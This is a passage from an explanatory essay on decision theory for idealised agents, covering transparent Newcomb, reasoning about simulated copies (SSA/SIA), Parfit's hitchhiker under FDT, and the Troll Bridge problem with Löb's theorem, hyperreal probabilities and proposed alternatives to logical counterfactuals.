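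Being updateless doesn't help, because there is no earlier, less informed point of view from which refusing to smoke looks pointless. Causal UDT smokes, while evidential UDT mostly doesn't. Demski took this as some evidence for the causal version, though he admitted that robots like these are badly designed.

TDT's original formulation doesn't cover such robots. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the theory doesn't apply to an agent that can't observe its own utility function. If the robots could observe their preferences, the tickle defence would apply, and EDT smoke-lovers would smoke too.

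A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* turned the example against CDT by changing the payoffs. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover who is about to be destroyed and −90 to one who isn't, perhaps because it later causes a terrible illness. For the other robots smoking is always worth −100, and not smoking is worth 0 to everyone. Only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so an EDT smoke-lover infers from its choice that the hunter is coming, and smokes for a gain of 10. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and doesn't smoke.

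Another commenter thought CDT was right to refuse, given how little the robot knows about itself. The first commenter's explanation applies to both examples. The robot considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, but evaluates it with a smoke-lover's preferences. If it evaluated each possibility with the matching preferences, its choice would no longer depend on its type, and so could not give it this roundabout information. That seems a good reason not to rely much on the example, which shows that the two versions of UDT can differ, but in a robot whose beliefs and preferences don't fit together.

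### Transparent boxes

Demski kept believing that CDT and EDT are equivalent until he considered Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. In this version, Omega perfectly simulates the agent facing two full boxes. It puts $1,000 in the real large box only if the simulated agent leaves the small box, which holds $100.

A real agent therefore never takes both boxes after seeing them full. Exploration doesn't change this, because the simulation includes any exploratory choice. Demski often thought of exploration as a rule against taking any action that you are nearly certain you will take. An agent with this rule sees two full boxes, becomes certain that it will take only the large one, and so has to take both, which Demski called a really weird reason to take both. If the simulated agent does this, the real large box will be empty.

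Infinitesimals don't rescue the agent either. Suppose it almost certainly takes only the large box when it sees two full ones. Give probability ε to its being disposed to take both and Omega foreseeing this, and ε² to its taking both after Omega's simulation has somehow failed. Before the agent looks, a disposition to take both is worth

st( (ε × $100 + ε² × $1,100) / (ε + ε²) ) = $100,

which is much worse than $1,000. But when the agent sees that the large box is full, it can rule out the case with probability ε. Only the ε² case is left, the ratio becomes ε²/ε² = 1, and taking both boxes is worth $1,100. As long as the agent trusts its eyes and the payoff rule, no other choice of infinitesimals changes this, because the large box is full in every case that remains. The distribution contained the right dependence, and updating removed it.

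Demski thought the natural remedy is for the agent to accept that it might be in the simulation. Seeing a full box then doesn't tell it what is in the real box, and taking both boxes might cause the real one to be empty. But an agent that reasons this way about glass boxes might as well do so in every problem where somebody simulates it, including counterfactual mugging, and it will then generally act like a UDT agent. Demski had previously treated counterfactuals and updatelessness as two separate problems, and had blamed any bad result of CDT=EDT reasoning on a lack of updatelessness. He now doubted that one could separate them.

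Schwarz considers the recommendation to take only the large box insane. He compares it to blackmail in which you can avoid ruin by paying $1. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If an agent is certain it isn't in a simulation, this objection is hard to answer without arguing that the agent should choose the policy that was best in advance.

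### Causal and evidential routes to UDT

An agent that might be in a simulation needs a rule for deciding which of its copies it is likely to be. Philosophers have two main candidates, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). SSA keeps the probability of each possible history of the world and divides it equally among the agent's positions in that history. SIA gives every position the full probability of its history, then scales the probabilities down so that they add up to 1. SIA therefore favours histories that contain more copies of the agent.

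Jessica Taylor proved that, when agents can't remember earlier observations, an agent using CDT with SIA could follow any policy that is optimal for UDT. Caspar Oesterheld then showed that EDT with SSA gives each policy the same expected value as UDT, at least when the agent faces only one kind of choice. Demski summarised both results by saying that the right way to reason about one's copies depends on whether one prefers CDT or EDT. On this view, one can't tell from UDT's behaviour whether it is causal or evidential, because either theory can reproduce that behaviour with a suitable rule for reasoning about copies.

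Dai pointed out that the match is far from exact, using a variant of the absent-minded driver. A driver passes two identical exits and at each one can't remember whether it is the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the expected value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

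This is highest at *p* = 1, so the driver should always continue. UDT gives this answer, and so does EDT with SSA, because the probabilities of the driver's positions in each history add up to that history's probability, so the sum is the same.

CDT with SIA can get stuck on a worse policy. Suppose the driver's policy is always to leave. It can then be certain that it is at the first exit. If it continued just this once, it would still leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1, so it leaves now. The better policy, always continuing, is also stable under CDT with SIA. Taylor's result requires only that stability, but nothing makes the driver switch to the better policy.

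*Operationalizing FDT* gives a similar example for a deterministic agent. Someone simulates the agent three times, charges it $1 for each copy that presses a green button, and pays $1,000 if at least two copies press it. A CDT copy that expects the other two not to press expects that pressing would only cost $1.

Demski accepted Dai's correction and added it to his post. Dai ranked the theories by how well they coordinate copies of an agent. CDT with SIA can't even coordinate copies that make the same observation. EDT with SSA can coordinate those copies, but not ones that make different observations, like the two that had to press different buttons. UDT 1.0 can probably handle some cases with different observations, but others seem to need UDT 1.1.

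The pairings also matter because EDT with SIA counts some copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Suppose that at each waking she can stake $3 to win $1 if the coin landed tails. Under SIA, the probability of tails is 2/3. Under EDT, she also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at both tails wakings, so she expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents. But she wins $2 half the time and loses $3 half the time, an average loss of 50 cents. According to *Operationalizing FDT*, functional decision theory has the same problem, because it also credits one decision with what many copies do. The post proposes never updating on observations.

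### What should the agent forget?

Functional decision theory grew out of TDT and UDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* bases it on "subjunctive dependence", which means that all implementations of a mathematical function give the same result for logical reasons, even when we suppose that the result is different from the actual one. *Operationalizing FDT* examines exactly what it means to suppose a different result, and tests the possible answers on Parfit's hitchhiker.

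A traveller is stranded in the desert, and being rescued is worth 1,000 to them. A driver who predicts perfectly will rescue the traveller only if the traveller will pay 1 on reaching town. The traveller is now in town. Should they pay?

In ordinary CDT, anything downstream of an action lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it. But in a logical graph, the rescue is downstream of the traveller's algorithm, and the traveller has already observed the rescue. An intervention therefore has to specify both whether to cut the arrows into the decision node and whether to forget what the agent knows about the nodes downstream of it.

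| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave the incoming arrows | Refuses to pay (ordinary EDT) | Pays |

A traveller that remembers the rescue compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, while one that forgets the rescue compares 999 with 0. TDT belongs in the top right cell because its rule already leaves the decision's parents unchanged and recalculates its descendants. Demski's conditional probabilities belong in the bottom row. An agent using them can choose to pay if it forgets that it is in town and nearly all the infinitesimal probability of refusing falls on cases where the driver foresaw the refusal.

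Agents using either theory in the right-hand cells pay the driver, but the two theories differ in a logical version of XOR Blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Its death is not downstream of its decision about the money. If the agent cuts the incoming arrows, burning the $10 makes no difference to its chance of dying, so it keeps the money. If it leaves the arrows in place and conditions on its decision, burning the money implies that it will live, so it burns the money. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open which approach is right, and expresses doubt that an agent could find such a proof unless one of the facts depended on the other.

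The agent also has to know which facts are downstream. The post suggests measuring dependence by how much the shortest proofs of two facts have in common, or more loosely, by whether having a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. This works even when the agent already knows both facts, so it wouldn't need to return to an earlier state of ignorance. A commenter objected that a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove, so the measure can't show that one fact counts against another. The measure is also symmetric, so it could link the traveller's algorithm to the rescue, but showing which depends on the other would take further facts about the pattern of dependences.

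Forgetting downstream facts doesn't make an agent fully updateless. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin in counterfactual mugging, and the agent has calculated the digit and knows that it lost. The digit isn't downstream because it doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the agent doesn't forget it. With either cell on the right, the agent keeps its $100 unless it also goes back to a prior in which the digit was still uncertain.

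## Does the Troll Bridge problem show that counterfactuals cannot be conditional probabilities?

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can cross a river by wading or by using a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent uses it for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Wading is worse than crossing the bridge safely and better than being blown up. Sam Eisenstat found the underlying result, and Demski explained it in *Troll Bridge* (2019). The result is probably the most serious objection to using conditional probabilities as counterfactuals, because an agent that does so can refuse to use the bridge however good its chances are.

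### The proof

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent wades | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can prove that wading gets 0, so it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing gets +10.

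Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument works within PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing gets +10, so PA proves that as well.
3. PA can retrace the agent's search, so it also proves that the agent crosses. It therefore proves that the payoff is both −10 and +10, which makes PA inconsistent.
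4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves X, X is true. This argument is itself a proof in PA of "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem, PA then proves X, so the agent wades.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, although it seems to allow circular reasoning. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", and add not-X to PA as an axiom. The stronger theory proves that PA doesn't prove X. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because any contradiction between PA and not-X would give a proof of X in PA. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. So the stronger theory is inconsistent, which means that PA proves X.

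The theorem also holds outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it, for logics with self-referring sentences, from three conditions: the agent believes whatever the logic proves, believes what follows from its beliefs by "if–then" reasoning, and, when it believes something, believes that it believes it. As a result, several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the theorem.

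Limiting the length of the agent's proofs doesn't reliably help either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that the other cooperates. Both searches succeed once k is large enough, even though this seems circular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this kind of cooperation as a surprising success of Löb's theorem, which also keeps the agent in Troll Bridge from crossing.

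Eisenstat had found a similar effect in his earlier example, in which the better action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* considers an agent that searches only proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that the better action yields 0 grows only logarithmically with n, while every proof that it yields 10 is longer than n. The agent therefore finds only the proof that the action yields 0.

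### Is it a mistake to refuse?

Demski objects that the proof-searching agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge. Demski doesn't blame it for wading, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

Eisenstat blames the backward inference from the agent's action to its proof search. The search causes the action, so intervening on the action in a causal graph would cut the link between them. The inference is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent crossed.

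A commenter on Demski's post thought the reasoning sounded sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that the mistake isn't obvious, but compared the reasoning to judging a chess move by assuming that only a madman would play it. Such a player could avoid a good move because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player always avoids it.

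The case against refusing is much stronger for an agent that can weigh risks. In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. It follows a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, crossing if P(cross) is zero and wading if P(wade) is zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, wading if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) was zero.

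Suppose again that PA proves X. If P(cross) is positive, the expected utility of crossing is −10, so the agent wades. If it crosses, P(cross) must have been zero, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves X, X is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and wades.

The prior makes no difference, because every prior that respects proofs must give X probability 1. The size of the loss makes no difference either. Even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, this agent would still wade, although crossing would be worthwhile for any agent that gave itself more than about a one in ten million chance of getting across safely. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, gives a similar example in which the agent's prior probability of an explosion is only 0.0001. He argues that the agent should rely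 on that prior, because its conditional reasoning starts from a contradiction.

The agent only has to respect the proofs it sees and eventually see this one, even if it doesn't know every theorem. Demski states without proof that an agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each crossing, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

Demski contrasts this with an agent that learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs. A troll can deter some of these agents by blowing up the bridge whenever they cross as an experiment. But an agent that starts out optimistic keeps crossing, so the outcome depends on its initial beliefs, whereas optimism doesn't help in the Troll Bridge problem itself.

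The probabilistic troll punishes agents for following the chicken rule, but dropping the rule brings back the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. Random exploration doesn't avoid this dilemma, because an exploring agent also takes actions for reasons other than their being good ideas. Demski shows that if the troll punishes exploration as well, the Löbian argument works against an exploring agent.

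### What infinitesimals change

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of Troll Bridge with hyperreal probabilities, but we can work out that they would affect the probabilistic argument's step from "PA proves that crossing gets −10" to "the expected utility of crossing is −10". Whether this step is valid depends on how strictly the agent respects proofs.

Suppose, as the argument does, that PA proves X. Here are two hyperreal distributions for an agent that is all but certain to wade:

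| What happens | Strict respect for proofs | Infinitesimal doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wades | 1 − ε | 1 − ε − ε² |
| Crosses, bridge explodes | ε | ε² |
| Crosses safely | 0 | ε |
| Expected utility of crossing, rounded | −10 | +10 |

In the strict column, X has probability exactly 1, so crossing safely has probability exactly zero. The probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses is ε/ε = 1, and it would also be 1 if ε were a half, so the argument still holds. Spreading the infinitesimal probability over nonstandard models of PA doesn't help, because X is a theorem, so the bridge explodes in every model where the agent crosses.

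In the other column, X has probability 1 − ε, which still rounds to 1, but the agent expects +10 from crossing. If PA proves X and the agent crosses, it no longer follows that P(cross) was zero, because the agent may have crossed after comparing expected utilities, which the troll doesn't punish. PA therefore can't show that X's provability implies X, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers loosening an agent's respect for logic to block the argument. He calls this "worryingly unprincipled", because an agent that then improved its beliefs by following logic more closely could make much worse decisions as a result. Infinitesimal doubt is the mildest form of this looseness, since nobody could make more than an infinitesimal profit by betting against it. Demski's hyperreal proposal already needs such looseness to give refutable sentences about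 ordinary programs a nonzero probability.

The drawback is that proofs no longer determine what the agent expects from actions it is almost certain not to take. If we swap ε and ε² in the right-hand column, the agent expects −10 again, just as that swap made the $10 bill look worthless.

The remedy that worked for the banknotes also works in the simplest version of Troll Bridge. The payoff rule stays exact, and the infinitesimal doubt goes in the definition of the agent's program. Supposing that the agent crosses then means supposing that it departs from its program, so nothing follows about which proofs it found, and PA is as likely to be consistent as before. This blocks the inference that Eisenstat blamed. If the agent assigns probability p to PA being inconsistent, crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, and the agent crosses if p is below 1/2.

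But a troll might reasonably count a malfunction as a dumb reason for crossing. Nearly all the infinitesimal probability of crossing then falls on cases where the bridge explodes. If PA can prove this about the agent's beliefs, it can again prove that the agent would never choose to cross if X were provable, and the Löbian argument works again. Troll Bridge therefore rules out conditional probabilities that respect every proof exactly and is a problem for some that don't, but it does not rule out every hyperreal conditional.

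### Demski's middle way

By 2021, Demski had come to see the problem as a conflict between two theories of counterfactuals. According to the inferential theory, an agent should work out the consequences of an action by adding the action to what it knows and seeing what follows. A Bayesian agent does this by conditioning on the action, and a proof-searching agent does it by adding the action as an axiom. Almost any version of the theory fails Troll Bridge, because "crossing leads to an explosion" and "I cross" together imply an explosion.

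The subjective theory treats counterfactuals more the way Bayesians treat degrees of belief. The laws of probability require a person's beliefs to fit together, but they don't determine the prior. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise impose a few rules of coherence and otherwise let agents differ. Demski's minimal version, permissive CDT, has one basic rule: if B would lead to A, and B happens, then A happens. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual by taking the action. It can do this when the information seems worth the risk, but it isn't forced to explore.

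Permissive CDT can cross the bridge, because a proof that crossing leads to an explosion doesn't have to change the agent's counterfactual estimate. For this reason, Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. But permissive CDT lets counterfactual estimates differ from conditional ones for actions the agent might really take, which exposes the agent to Demski's Dutch book. Demski reports that the Dutch book argument eventually persuaded Eisenstat too.

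Demski proposes a middle way, in which counterfactuals in fact match conditional probabilities but aren't computed from them. Take an agent whose counterfactual estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. If PA proved X, its conditional estimate for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual estimate could stay at 10. It would then cross for a good reason, and the troll wouldn't blow up the bridge. Supposing that PA proves X therefore doesn't lead to an explosion, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove X. Since PA doesn't in fact prove X, the conditional estimate can also be 10. The two estimates differ only under a false supposition, so a bookie can't exploit the difference.

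The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two estimates differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting, because the troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT doesn't cross.

The example assumes the estimate of 10 that a theory ought to produce, and Demski says he has not constructed such a theory. Its rules would have to make counterfactual and conditional estimates converge as the agent learns, without letting a proof about crossing determine the counterfactual. One of his candidates is a new kind of conditional bet, which pays out if A and B both happen and refunds the stake if B doesn't. In an ordinary market, traders can build such a bet from simpler ones, but a proof that B rules out A makes it worthless. Demski wants the bet to be a basic contract whose price responds to what happens when B occurs and not to proofs of this kind.

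This means giving up the inference from "B implies A" to "the probability of A given B is 1". Demski suspects that this is more radical than the usual philosophical objection to the ratio formula, since philosophers who reject the formula as a definition still accept it when B has positive probability. Hyperreals with infinitesimal doubt are less drastic, because they keep the ratio formula and break the inference only after rounding, and only for actions with infinitesimal probability. With Demski's new bets, the agent would have to disregard the proof even for actions with ordinary probability, and he expects that it would still need the chicken rule for actions with probability zero.

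The same choice arises with Popper functions as with hyperreals. In a 2020 comment, Demski claimed that an agent could escape both the 5-and-10 problem and Troll Bridge by treating conditional probability as basic. That can't be enough on its own, because a Popper function can also give every theorem probability 1 under every non-contradictory condition. An agent using such a function would refuse to cross for the same reason as before.

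### Doing without logical counterfactuals

That comment was a reply to Jessica Taylor, who argued in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) that the search for logical counterfactuals is misguided. A world in which a program returns something it doesn't return contains a contradiction, so reasoning about it must fail at some point. Taylor proposes two approaches that avoid such worlds.

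Counterfactual nonrealism holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each action. Once it has worked out its action, the question no longer applies. This explains why the alternatives seem open, but it makes them depend on who is considering them. An observer with a faster computer may already know the agent's action and see only one possibility, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Taylor also conceded that nonrealism probably needs the chicken rule and so has trouble with Troll Bridge.

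By the time of the post, Taylor preferred policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot reads that its source code is A, and code A makes it turn left. On this view, if it had turned right, its code would have been B and it would have read B, which involves no contradiction. Schwarz similarly suggests that an agent should suppose it is another kind of agent, but Taylor adds that the robot's observations of its own code also change.

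Demski objected that the most plausible world in which the robot has different code might differ from the real one in other ways. Suppose the robot has learned over many rounds that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. If a robot with that history still turns right, it must come from an unusual world, and in that world turning right might pay $100. The real robot could then turn right, expecting $100, and get $5.

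Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require something stranger, that a program built to maximise its payoff turns right when left is obviously better. A more natural conclusion is that the program isn't a pure maximiser. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in the way he had described. I think his objection is serious, because a consistent story about different code can still be a bad guide to the present choice.

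In the simplest version of Troll Bridge, an agent that imagines having different code has no reason to think arithmetic would be inconsistent, so it can cross. But the result depends on which code it imagines, and Taylor notes that many ways of changing the program, such as inserting a special instruction to cross, are "stupid" and could provoke a troll. Taylor doesn't consider the theory well worked out, and claims only that it has better prospects than logical counterfactuals because contradictions don't block it from the start.

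### Keeping the conditionals

Another response is to accept that the agent wades. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* finds the lesson of Troll Bridge unclear and prefers evidential UDT anyway, because it lets similar but not identical agents cooperate. This is a reasonable practical judgement, since agents that resemble each other are much more common than trolls that inspect proofs. Demski doesn't claim that cases like Troll Bridge come up often. He uses the problem to test definitions of counterfactuals, so a failure matters even if it is rare. But he also allows that the problem may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

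No direct solution seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up a related difficulty with Löb's theorem in studying when an agent will keep its properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle in earlier work on this question, which studied agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory. But probabilities don't remove the difficulty in Troll Bridge, where the agent refuses to cross because a proof has already fixed its conditional probability at 1.
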